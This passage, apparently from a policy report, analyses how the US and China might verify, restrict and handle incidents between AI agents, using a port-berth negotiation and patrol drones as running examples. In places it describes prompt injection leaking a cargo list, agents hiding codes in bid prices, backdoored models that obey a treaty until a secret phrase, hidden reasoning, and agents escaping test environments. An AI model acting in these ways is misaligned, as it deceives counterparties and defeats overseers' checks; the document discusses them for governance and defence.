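The calculation fails if the port can leave sessions out before it computes the hash. Suppose it holds 100,000 sessions, of which 1,000 break the rules. If it leaves out those 1,000, inspectors who draw 300 sessions from the rest will find no violations.

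| Violations left out of the declared set | Violations still in it | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 500 | 500 | 78% |
| 900 | 100 | 26% |
| 990 | 10 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

If the port leaves every violation out of its declaration, a larger sample doesn't help. The inspectors could read all 99,000 declared sessions, find no violations, and mistakenly report that the port had passed.

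The inspectors therefore need separate evidence that the list is complete. This is easier to get for conversations than for training runs, because every negotiation involves another party that may have its own records, while a training run may leave records in only one country. If the shipping company's list includes a session that the port's list lacks, the port would have to explain the omission. A tap on the port's connection would give a second count of the sessions. These checks are weaker if the shipping company is colluding with the port, and they miss undeclared channels.

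The port could also declare a session but falsify it. It can't easily change the messages, since the shipping company has a signed copy, but it could invent innocent private steps to go with them. Inspectors with a copy of the model could re-run the session to see whether the model produces those steps. Baker and colleagues think an exact replay is feasible if the operator records the random numbers the model used and both sides round their arithmetic in the same way. For an agent, the operator would also have to save every reply from its tools, such as the berth schedule at that minute. Some models process requests in batches, and one request can affect how the model handles another, so replaying the port's session might require messages that belong to other customers.

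### What weapons inspectors have had access to

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. For up to 13 years, each could keep as many as 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants. Americans watched the gates at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Inspectors could check only what left the plant, and only if it was big enough to hold a banned missile or one of its stages. They had no right to move freely inside.

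The Votkinsk plant kept making the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20, so the Americans X-rayed shipments and could open a few canisters a year. Inspectors could also tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a detector that did this without greatly disrupting work at the base. They argue that AI has no comparable physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof that a system is harmful or harmless.

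A hash can identify a model as surely as the neutrons identified a missile. But inspectors who identified an SS-20 knew that the treaty banned it, while knowing which model the port runs doesn't tell inspectors whether it fixes prices. A guard at the gate is also less useful when the product is a file. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strict enough to keep a model from ever leaving its data center, which they thought would take one to five years to achieve. That wouldn't help with an agent built on a model that anyone can download.

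Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. That state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and can take up to four and a half days after they arrive to let them into the site. No state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared looking foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

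That timetable suits chemicals, which leave traces in soil and pipes, but the port could wipe a server in minutes. A challenge inspection of an agent would make sense only if the port had already deposited hashes of the agent's sessions. Inspectors could then arrive days later and ask for the records matching those hashes, and the port would be breaking the agreement if any were missing.

Nuclear inspection is the most useful model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) places cameras, seals and radiation sensors in nuclear plants, and many of them send data to its headquarters in Vienna. The devices sign their data and sit in cases that show tampering, so a plant's operator can't substitute old pictures without being detected. Baker and colleagues note that operators can in turn inspect some of the devices for hidden functions. A signed, sealed counter on the port's connection would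 work in much the same way, but it would measure much less. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that goes into a plant and compare it with what comes out, but conversations have no equivalent balance to check.

The host also has to keep cooperating. In February 2021 Iran let some of the agency's cameras continue recording but kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed many of the cameras. The agency could not reconstruct what had happened in the meantime. An agreement on agents should therefore require the host to send the counts and hashes abroad every day, even if the sessions stay in the host country.

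### The conflict between assurance and secrecy

Giving an inspector more access may also reveal more to a rival. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political problem for some agreements. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security forces would help foreign powers attack him. His fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. An inspector at the port might likewise see which ships carry military cargo, and the port's operators could reasonably assume that Washington would hear about it.

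The evidence could be moved to a neutral site. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both states build, guard and monitor together. The port would send in encrypted sessions, the inspectors would send in their tests, and neither would see the other's material. Only a verdict would leave the data center. The site could also be used to run two rival agents against each other. The proposal needs serious work, because a state with physical access to the machines might find a way to extract the data, and the two governments would first have to agree on a location.

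Software might not be able to judge difficult cases, and human assessors would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues would therefore let assessors look only at what the inspected state had agreed to show, and report only a yes or no for each judgment. They mention that assessors might signal the answer with a flag visible to both sides from outside the building. Afterwards, the assessors might have to stay out of government and AI companies for years. In an extreme version they would live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues think is unworkable in most cases. Microsoft and Huawei have already used less drastic arrangements, letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

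Limiting the answers to yes or no helps only if the two sides also limit the questions. Suppose the inspectors ask whether the shipping company's highest price is above $50,000, then whether it is above $25,000 or $75,000, depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. If the price is a whole number of dollars up to $100,000, seventeen answers would reveal it exactly. The two sides should fix the questions in advance and ask for one verdict on the whole sample, since separate verdicts on 300 sessions would reveal much more.

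The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets an inspected state protect its secrets through "managed access". The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may also have staff log off their computers, which would make it impossible to inspect an agent running on them. For agents, the nearest equivalent to managed access is a log with some fields redacted. States can also plan ahead to keep sensitive work separate from what will be inspected. Scher and Thiergart advise states to keep AI data centers away from military sites, and a port that serves warships could run its commercial agent on separate servers.

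Delaying inspection can also reduce the conflict. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could agree to wait before anyone checks the records. Last quarter's berth fees are worth little to a competitor, so the port might accept a review every three months. Delayed checks would not help stop two cyber agents, but inspection can do little in that case anyway, because an attacker will not declare its agent. Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements on developing cyberweapons infeasible because states can build and store the weapons in secret.

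A neutral data center would cost the shipping company and the port far more than any dispute over a berth. They could get much of the benefit from an auditor they both accept, who has the right to select 300 sessions a quarter and compare the two companies' lists. Governments might pay for the data center if they expected to use it for AI training as well.

### The patrol drones

Navies are the least likely to accept such inspections. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as the hardest to verify of the agreements they examined. They judge the prospects for verification "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. An inspector who learned how a patrol boat's software recognizes other vessels, for example, might also learn how to fool it.

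Suppose the two navies had nonetheless pledged that a human would authorize any use of weapons. Inspectors could examine a boat's wiring and confirm that its software can't fire the gun without a signal from outside. This would be worth knowing, because such a boat couldn't open fire while its link was jammed. But Harack and colleagues point out that an automated system on shore could send the signal. The inspectors would still not know whether a person had given the order.

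Inspectors could also compare the boat's software with a declared version, but the navy could load something different as soon as they left the pier. The navy could rule that out only by giving up updates or letting the rival supervise every one, and no navy that expects to fight would agree to either.

The hashed logs described earlier are more promising. A neutral facility could examine a boat's log months later, perhaps after a conflict had ended. If every boat sent a hash hourly or even daily, the rival could count the boats at sea. Harack and colleagues suggest hiding the number by combining the hashes from the whole fleet and releasing them once a day or once a week. But a boat on a long patrol might run out of storage, and a log that was false when hashed would still match its hash.

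For now, a rival is more likely to inspect a drone by capturing it than by agreement. In December 2016 a Chinese warship took a US Navy underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it five days later. Navies therefore have reason to design drones that reveal as little as possible if captured, which also makes the drones harder to inspect by agreement.

Each navy may be willing to offer only a demonstration. It could invite the other side's officers aboard one boat, with the radar and sonar covered, and show them that the gun does not fire until a signal arrives from shore. The visitors could not check the other boats in the fleet.

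## Slowing, limiting or closing a channel

A government that can't inspect a rival's agent can still restrict its own companies' and armed forces' contact with that agent. The US shipping company wouldn't need the Chinese port's consent to cap what its agent may pay, make it wait before each reply, or stop it from dealing with the port.

Setting rules that bind both sides is harder. In Reid and colleagues' proposed framework, the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share. The port's terms for booking a berth could give the port and the shipping company common rules. Two hostile cyber agents have no common rules, so each state can restrict only its own agent and network.

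### Seven restrictions, from mildest to strongest

| Restriction | Who can impose it | What it prevents | What it costs | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message formats | Both sides together, or whoever runs the booking system | Planted instructions and most hidden codes | Agents can't explain anything unusual | An agent labels a threat as an offer |
| Limits on topics or actions | Each company over its own agent, or a shared gateway | Deals and disclosures beyond the agent's authority | Staff have to handle the exceptions | An agent splits one forbidden deal into two permitted ones |
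| Rate limits | Companies and gateways; carriers only roughly | Floods of messages and fast spirals | Slow service at busy times | Junk uses up the allowance and a real warning can't get through |
| Delays | Companies, gateways or carriers | Deals that close before anyone can look | Offers go out of date | Agents act on old information |
| Human approval | The company or navy that runs the agent | Commitments that nobody authorized | Staff time | People approve without reading |
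| Approved lists of agents | Gateways, registries or states | Contact with unknown agents | New firms can't get in | A spy's agent gets onto the list and looks trustworthy |
| Full cut-off | Companies, developers, hosts, carriers or states | All messages on that channel | Trade stops | Agents switch channels, or the rival suspects an attack |

How well the milder restrictions work depends on small details. If the format lets an agent bid any whole number of dollars, the agent can hide a message in the price. The last three digits can stand for 1,000 different code words, and using them changes the price by less than $1,000. If the format accepts only multiples of $1,000, this code no longer works, though the agents could still signal through their choice of day or berth.

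Limits on actions are more dependable than limits on topics. Software can enforce a spending cap with simple arithmetic, but it has to judge language to enforce a topic limit, so a filter for dangerous goods might block a legal shipment of fireworks. The cap should be in ordinary software outside the language model, because a planted instruction can get a model to ignore its own rules. This is easy to neglect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security study of academic designs for AI traders, found no design that described trading limits or an emergency stop outside the model.

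Having people approve every exchange would require a large staff. If agents in the two countries held a million exchanges a day and a person spent one minute on each, the job would take about 2,080 people working eight hours a day. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would have people check agents' outputs where they affect real systems, for example through a payment. At the port, a manager would then approve the final booking without reviewing the forty messages before it. The proposal also includes automatic circuit breakers that start with rate limits and go up to a full pause. Starting with rate limits makes sense because most bursts of unusual traffic will have a harmless cause.

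Either a state or a model developer can cut off a channel completely. A developer can cancel a customer's access, which will stop the customer's agent even in the middle of a negotiation. A state can suspend a whole service under the ITU Constitution, provided it notifies the other members. But blocking a channel leaves the agents at both ends running. A cyber agent already inside a network may carry on with its last instructions, and the port's agent might try email instead.

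### What a ten-second hold does

The shipping company's agent and the port's agent normally settle within a minute. If a gateway holds each of their 40 messages for ten seconds, the exchange takes nearly seven minutes longer. A duty manager would have time to see an alert, read the latest offers and stop the deal.

The same hold would be dangerous for the patrol boats. Two boats approaching head-on at 30 knots each get about 31 meters closer every second. If one asks the other which way it will turn, holding the question and the reply adds 20 seconds. The boats get about 620 meters closer in that time, so if they started 500 meters apart, they would collide before the reply arrived.

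Delay can also destabilize two machines that react to each other. When a shower responds slowly, people tend to turn the tap too far one way and then too far the other. Boats steering by ten-second-old reports of each other's position might overcorrect in the same way.

Agents may adapt to the hold by writing fewer, longer messages. If they fitted the whole negotiation into eight messages, the hold would add only 80 seconds. A single seven-minute wait before a deal becomes binding would be better, because the manager would get the same time however the agents bargain. A government could similarly let its own cyber agent block hostile traffic at once but require a person to review any counterattack first, although the attacker will not agree to wait during that review.

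### The flash crash and the trading halts

Stock markets have the longest record of slowing machines that react to each other. On May 6, 2010, a fund company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US regulators' joint report, the program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before.

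Leading US share indexes fell and recovered within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The price in the futures market stopped falling when the Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds, and it began to rise as buyers returned.

The stock market had its own halts, but they required the Dow Jones index to fall at least 10 percent, and it fell about 9 percent that day. In June 2010 the SEC, the US stock market regulator, approved a trial of five-minute trading pauses for individual shares whose price moved sharply within five minutes. The exchanges proposed a replacement in April 2011 (Federal Register, *Joint industry plan order approving the eighteenth amendment*, 2019). The SEC approved this "limit up-limit down" plan in 2012,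 together with lower thresholds for market-wide halts.

Under the plan, each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and trades outside the band can't go through. *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from the brokers' regulator FINRA, explains that the width of the band depends on the type of share and its price. With a 5 percent band, a share that has averaged $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The market-wide rules are instead based on falls from the previous day's close, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020).

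| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A share's price reaches the edge of its band and stays there for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause in that share, which the exchange can extend |
| The S&P 500 falls 7 percent | 15-minute halt in all shares, once a day and not after 3:25 p.m. |
| The S&P 500 falls 13 percent | Another 15-minute halt, on the same terms |
| The S&P 500 falls 20 percent | Trading ends for the day |

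The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence that a very short stop can break a spiral between programs, though it is a single case. The evidence on longer halts is mixed. The 7 percent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and the fall did not reach 13 percent on any of them, though the index closed down 12 percent on March 16. Nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

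A halt can also speed up selling, because traders who expect the market to close soon have a reason to sell before it does. In October 1997 a 350-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in less than half an hour, which closed the market for the day. The SEC raised the thresholds the following year, partly from concern that early halts might cause panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. In January 2016 new rules in China paused trading after a 5 percent fall and ended it for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later the rules ended the session after about a quarter of an hour of actual trading, and the regulator suspended them that evening.

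Pausing trading in individual shares can disrupt trading in funds that hold them. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds then traded well below the value of the shares they held, partly because those shares had no reliable price.

AI traders could make such spirals deeper. In a simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 percent, the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3 percent. The simulation involved no attacker or hacked agent. A real fall that large would set off both 15-minute halts. But the agents would still be running the same model when trading resumed, so the halts would help only if people used the time to change the agents' instructions or new buyers arrived.

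Two governments that wanted circuit breakers for agents would first need something to measure, because a negotiation has no public number, like a share price, that shows it is going wrong. Message rate is the obvious substitute. If the port's agent usually sends 20 messages a minute to each customer, a gateway might pause an exchange that reached 200. Covering every channel is a bigger problem. The US halts also apply to trades away from the exchanges, so traders can't avoid them by going elsewhere. Agents that lose one internet channel can usually switch to another, and no regulator has authority over both countries' agents.

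### What the United States and China already restrict

Both countries limit each other's technology, mostly according to who owns it. On October 19, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and to remove those they had. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the order covers 102 agencies, including the State Department, and that no agency was publicly known to be using DeepSeek. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, so a State Department agent negotiating with China couldn't run on those models. Nothing reported about the order would stop that agent from exchanging messages with a Chinese agent that did. Private companies can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders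 removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), so the order doesn't affect the shipping company.

Limits on carriers could matter more. The US communications regulator, the FCC, had already barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from providing international service to the United States. On November 19, 2026, it also voted to block them from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). Direct access makes internet calling much cheaper, so the ban could affect Chinese agents that make phone calls, but it wouldn't affect agents that bargain over the internet. China's commerce ministry accused the FCC of pushing to decouple the two countries' telecommunications (The News International, 2026, *China has come forward to voice their concerns after FCC's telecom ban*).

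The FCC has also considered barring the three carriers from connecting to US networks at all and from running data centers in the United States. Both measures were still under consideration in late October, according to The Straits Times' *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (2026). China Unicom's American subsidiary, which has an obvious interest in opposing a ban, objected that Chinese-funded carriers are the main gateways for traffic between the two countries and that a complete ban would "fundamentally fracture" part of the global network. *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that an American telecom trade group also objected. The berth negotiation could probably continue under a ban through a carrier in Japan or Singapore, but it would be slower, and another government would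 be able to log or cut it.

The United States also limits foreign access to data. *2025 year in review national security*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that a data security regime took effect that year. Under it, the Justice Department prohibits or restricts deals that would give companies in China and several other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health records or precise locations. An agent that let a Chinese company's agent query an American insurer's database could break this rule, but an offer of $18,000 for a berth would not.

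China restricts foreign AI and carriers more thoroughly than the United States does. It blocks the main American chatbots, and since August 2023 companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to follow content rules and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. American companies add their own restrictions, as when Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, wherever they operate. China also limits foreign investors to 49 percent of a company that provides basic telecom services, and requires international internet traffic to pass through approved gateways. These gateways make it easier for China than for the United States to slow or cut agent traffic.

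In March 2024 China's internet regulator exempted data generated in international trade and cross-border transport from its export procedures, as long as the data include no personal information or anything the state classes as "important". The port's agent in the berth negotiation can therefore usually send its offers abroad. But the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval. If a deal went wrong and American investigators wanted the port's log, the port would need Beijing's approval to hand it over. An agreement that set a three-day deadline for handing over recordings, as the model clause does, would need to include that approval in advance.

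None of these measures limits how fast agents may bargain or what they may promise. Even with all of them in place, two permitted agents could keep escalating in response to each other.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A restriction can also be built into the agent. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that follow their state's instructions except where an action would breach a designated treaty. It adapts an earlier proposal by O'Keefe and others for agents that obey domestic law.

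Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would attack the other's port control systems, and an American cyber agent received an order to disable cranes at a Chinese port. In the simplest version of the design, the agent would write out its legal reasoning before acting. It would find the relevant article of the treaty, consider plausible readings and, if the text was unclear, look up rulings by an arbitration body. It would then estimate the risk that the attack would breach the treaty. If the treaty allowed a risk of up to 5 percent and the agent estimated 30 percent, it would refuse and perhaps suggest an alternative.

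A state might want a treaty-following agent for its own protection. An agent that is loyal but indifferent to law could break a treaty because it calculated that doing so would help its government, and the rival would have trouble telling whether the government had ordered the breach. The article also argues that two states with treaty-following agents would need fewer intrusive inspections of each other, since the agents would enforce the agreement.

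The legal reasoning is probably not the main obstacle. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The entries got average to superior scores, though judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organization. According to the article, agents at the time were too brittle for the job, but models have improved a great deal since.

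Verification is much harder, because even thousands of test orders might not reveal how the agent behaves in use, and a state could deliberately build in an exception. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. An agent could similarly obey the treaty until it received a secret phrase, which the rival's testers would be very unlikely to guess.

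Reading the agent's legal reasoning might not help. In experiments cited by the article, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models how to establish a rule of customary international law. The models described the correct method but then did a general literature search. Training that penalizes a model for openly planning misbehavior can teach it to leave the plan out of its written reasoning. An agent might also favor interpretations that suit its own government, and two agents that both appeared to follow the treaty could reach opposite conclusions about the same act.

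Both states could publish their agents' standing instructions and use signed hashes to check that the deployed agent is the one that was tested. But the hashes couldn't reveal a secret exception that was already in the agent when it was tested, or show that the state had no other agents. The article notes that a government might route a forbidden action through another department's agents, and it leaves private companies' agents for later work.

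A rival therefore can't confirm that a state's agents will follow a treaty, and shouldn't give up its logs and sensors for a promise that they will. The article suggests a more modest standard, in which both states test the agents until they are satisfied with the answers. This might be enough for rules on berth fees, where a mistake costs money, but not for trusting an agent with weapons. A navy would also worry that an enemy could exploit an agent's predictable refusal, for example by sending false evidence that a target was a hospital ship.

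### Cutting the link in a crisis

No state is publicly known to have cut a channel between its AI agents and a rival's during a crisis, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests how the rival might react. About an hour before Russian troops invaded in February 2022, a Russian cyberattack disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. A government that suddenly loses contact with a rival's systems therefore has reason to suspect that an attack is coming.

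Cutting a channel could sharply raise the rival's estimate of the chance of an attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 2 percent chance that the United States is about to attack. They also think it would cut the channel 60 percent of the time if it were planning an attack, and 5 percent of the time if it were not, because of a fault or a fear of hacking. If the channel closes, the estimated chance of an attack rises to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.049), or about 20 percent. If the United States paused the channel for harmless reasons often enough to raise the 5 percent to 30 percent, the estimate would rise only to about 4 percent. Regular, announced pauses would therefore make a cut less frightening, but also less useful as a warning of a real attack.

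Closing the channel also removes evidence that might calm both sides. As long as the port's agent keeps selling berths for next week, American analysts have some reason to think China doesn't expect to close the port. This evidence is weak, since a government planning a surprise might let bookings continue.

The two countries could keep most of this information by pausing commitments while letting messages continue. The agents could still exchange offers, but no booking would bind anyone until people on both sides lifted the pause. If a state had to close the channel, its gateway could send a signed message every minute confirming that the closure was deliberate and giving the time of the state's next review. The other side would then know that nobody had destroyed the equipment, though it would still want an explanation from the government.

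A third party could trigger an automatic cut-off by flooding the channel with messages, and each government might then blame the other for the silence. Software should therefore impose only short pauses that end by themselves, and a person should decide on anything longer.

With the patrol boats, the link most worth protecting is the one between each boat and its own headquarters. If a navy jams its rival's link, people ashore may be unable to order the boat to turn back. Depending on its software, the boat might then stop, head home or continue with its last order. Each navy could make a lost link less alarming by telling the other in advance that its boats stop when they lose contact, but this would also reveal that jamming is an easy way to stop them.

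## Raising and resolving an alarm between governments

Pausing a channel gives officials time, but they still have to find out what happened and talk to the other government. Suppose software at the US shipping company flags a message from the Chinese port's agent. The message contained a planted instruction, and the company's agent obeyed it by sending the cargo list of a ship carrying spare parts for the US Navy. Officials can't tell from the message alone whether the port planned this or its agent picked up the instruction from another customer's text and passed it on.

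### From an alert to a settlement

No treaty sets out a procedure for such a case. One that borrowed from older incident agreements might look like this:

| Step | Who acts | What they can safely disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the log | Both companies and their carriers | The log's hash, which shows that a record exists |
| Judge severity | The company's security staff, then a government duty desk | Nothing yet |
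| Notify | The duty desk | The effect, the rough time and the agents involved |
| Ask questions | Both duty desks | Whatever the question itself gives away |
| Compare records | Technical staff from both sides, or an auditor they both accept | The disputed session, with prices and customers' names hidden |
| Settle responsibility | Foreign ministries, or the companies if only money is at stake | The facts that both sides accept |
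| Restore or restrict the channel | Each company or navy, on its government's advice | The new limits and the date of the next review |

The shipping company should save the messages and also its agent's instructions and exchanges with the model, which an update could erase. It should ask the port to do the same, although the request would warn a guilty port. If the port deposits daily hashes of its records, they would reveal tampering with older records but not with those from the last few hours.

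Before anyone calls Beijing, someone has to check that the alarm is real, preferably against a separate source. On November 9, 1979, a training program running on a live computer showed American commanders a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. The shipping company's staff could similarly check whether the cargo list had left the network.

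The notice can then be short. The American desk might write that an agent at the port sent an instruction at about 09:15 UTC, that a US company's agent disclosed confidential data as a result, and that the company has paused bookings. It would ask China to preserve the port's records and reply by noon. The notice reveals no intelligence source, because the port already has the message.

Asking about something that only a spy could have seen is much harder. Suppose American intelligence broke into the port's network and saw its agent fixing fees with a port in Malaysia. No American company took part in that conversation, so a precise question would expose the break-in. The American desk could instead ask about the visible effect, such as why both ports raised their fees within the same hour. The two governments could also agree that each desk sends twenty randomly chosen queries a week, so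 that a targeted one would stand out less. That would fail if the targeted queries were consistently more interesting than the random ones.

Governments sometimes reveal intelligence to prove an accusation, even when they may lose the source by doing so. In September 1983 the United States played recordings of Soviet fighter pilots at the UN to prove that the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner. Japan had recorded the pilots from a listening post, and Soviet forces reportedly changed their radio frequencies afterward.

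A government can often release a recording from the machine involved in an incident without revealing much that its rival doesn't know. In March 2023 the United States accused a Russian fighter of hitting the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea. Russia denied any contact and blamed the drone's own sharp maneuvering. Two days later the US military released video from the drone, which Russia already knew carried cameras. The video showed a jet dumping fuel as it approached, and then a damaged propeller. The two governments still disagreed about who was to blame, and they might also disagree after an incident between AI agents, even if both sides' logs matched.

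In the cargo case, matching logs could prove that the port's agent sent the instruction, but not that anyone meant it to. The governments may not need to settle whether anyone did. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people who died when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If each state answers for its companies' agents, as the model clause proposes, China could compensate the shipping company without conceding that the port had spied.

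To reopen the channel, the port could repair its agent and let an auditor replay the conversation that produced the planted instruction. The shipping company might then resume bookings in a fixed format for a month. If the port refused the replay, the company could require the fixed format indefinitely.

### When to send a notice

The governments would have to agree in advance which events require a notice. A list of observable events would be easier to apply than a rule covering any "serious AI incident", because the two sides could disagree about what counts as serious. SALT II had a similar problem. It banned encrypting missile test data only when the encryption impeded verification, and the two sides disagreed about when it did. The time limits here are guesses at what two governments might accept.

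| Event | Who hears about it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A disputed price or a double-booked berth | The two companies | Whatever their contract requires |
| An agent takes confidential data from the other country | The other government's duty desk | One day |
| An agent enters a system that runs a port, hospital or power grid | The duty desk | One hour |
| An uncrewed vehicle collides, fires or stops obeying orders near the other side's forces | The military line and the duty desk | Ten minutes |
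| Signs of interference with nuclear forces or missile warning | The leaders' hotline | At once |

Nuclear power has a similar system. Since 1990, governments have rated accidents on a seven-level scale, and they are expected to report anything rated level 2 or above to the IAEA within a day.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December 2026 that these incidents had led the European Commission to plan formal investigations. A similar incident could require notifying a rival state if its systems were hacked.

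An official should send a notice when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, L the harm that a prompt notice would prevent if it is, and C the harm that a false notice would cause. Sending the notice makes sense when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or when p is greater than C/(L + C). If L is 50 times C, the official should send a notice whenever p is above about 2 percent.

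In the earlier screening example, about 0.09 percent of the alarms were real, which is too low to justify a notice. A second check left 18 alarms a day, of which 8 were real, and that rate is easily high enough. But the desk would then send ten false notices a day, and each would do more harm as the other side stopped reading them. The list of events would have to exclude most of the 18, including the real ones that did little harm.

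### What the older lines carried

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) retells the Soviet ambassador's story of handing messages to a telegraph runner in Washington and praying that he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. The two governments agreed on a hotline the following June.

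The United States and the Soviet Union also made narrower arrangements. In 1971 they promised to warn each other about nuclear accidents, in 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters between their navies, and in 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals to exchange routine notices.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Format | Speed | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Any emergency that the leaders choose | Free text, each side writing in its own language | Minutes, plus translation | Several crises, including the 1967 Arab-Israeli war |
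| 1971 accidents agreement | A possible unauthorized detonation, unidentified objects on warning systems, interference with those systems, or certain planned missile launches | No fixed form; urgent notices go by hotline | "Immediately" for accidents; in advance for launches | Little public evidence of accident notices |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | Close encounters between ships or aircraft, and dangerous exercises | Short coded signals at sea; reports through naval attachés | Seconds or minutes at sea; yearly meetings for complaints | Fewer dangerous encounters, though not an end to them |
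| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Events listed in treaties, such as missile launches | Standard templates | Staff on duty day and night | More than 25,000 notices under New START alone |

The original hotline was a teleprinter, and text gave translators time to work and leaders time to think before they answered. In its best-known use, on June 8, 1967, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were heading toward the US intelligence ship *Liberty* to investigate an attack on it by Israeli forces. Moscow could easily have misread the flights. An AI channel might carry a similar message about a drone.

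The 1971 agreement's conditions for notification are more useful than its record. It covers unexplained events as well as a state's own mistakes, so a government can report interference with its warning radars without knowing who caused it. But most of its duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The government that would have to report the event makes that judgment, and it might prefer to stay silent.

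Naval officers ran the 1972 agreement with little involvement from diplomats and met every year to review complaints. John Lehman, who ran the US Navy for most of the 1980s, said that incidents had become much rarer. The agreement did not stop deliberate clashes. In February 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

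The risk reduction centers are the closest model for routine AI notices, because their staff exchange forms every day and don't have to decide whether each one is an emergency. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used them to warn Russia about election interference in October 2016, and reportedly got a noncommittal reply. The system has also worked during a war. In November 2024 Russia notified the United States about half an hour before it fired a new ballistic missile at Ukraine.

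### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, a gap that Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, calls remarkable given the pace of AI development. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume the talks. The first new session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

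Both governments announced the incident channel after Xi's state visit that month. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers it in one sentence, stating only that the two countries agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It also reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

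*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet calls the technology "super intelligence" and does not define an incident. Stan adds that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. That would be a high threshold, and the cargo list might not meet it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what should follow an alert. It is also unclear whether a government could use the channel to ask about the other side's models. In the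 shipping company's case, its government would need to do so, because the suspicious agent belongs to the port.

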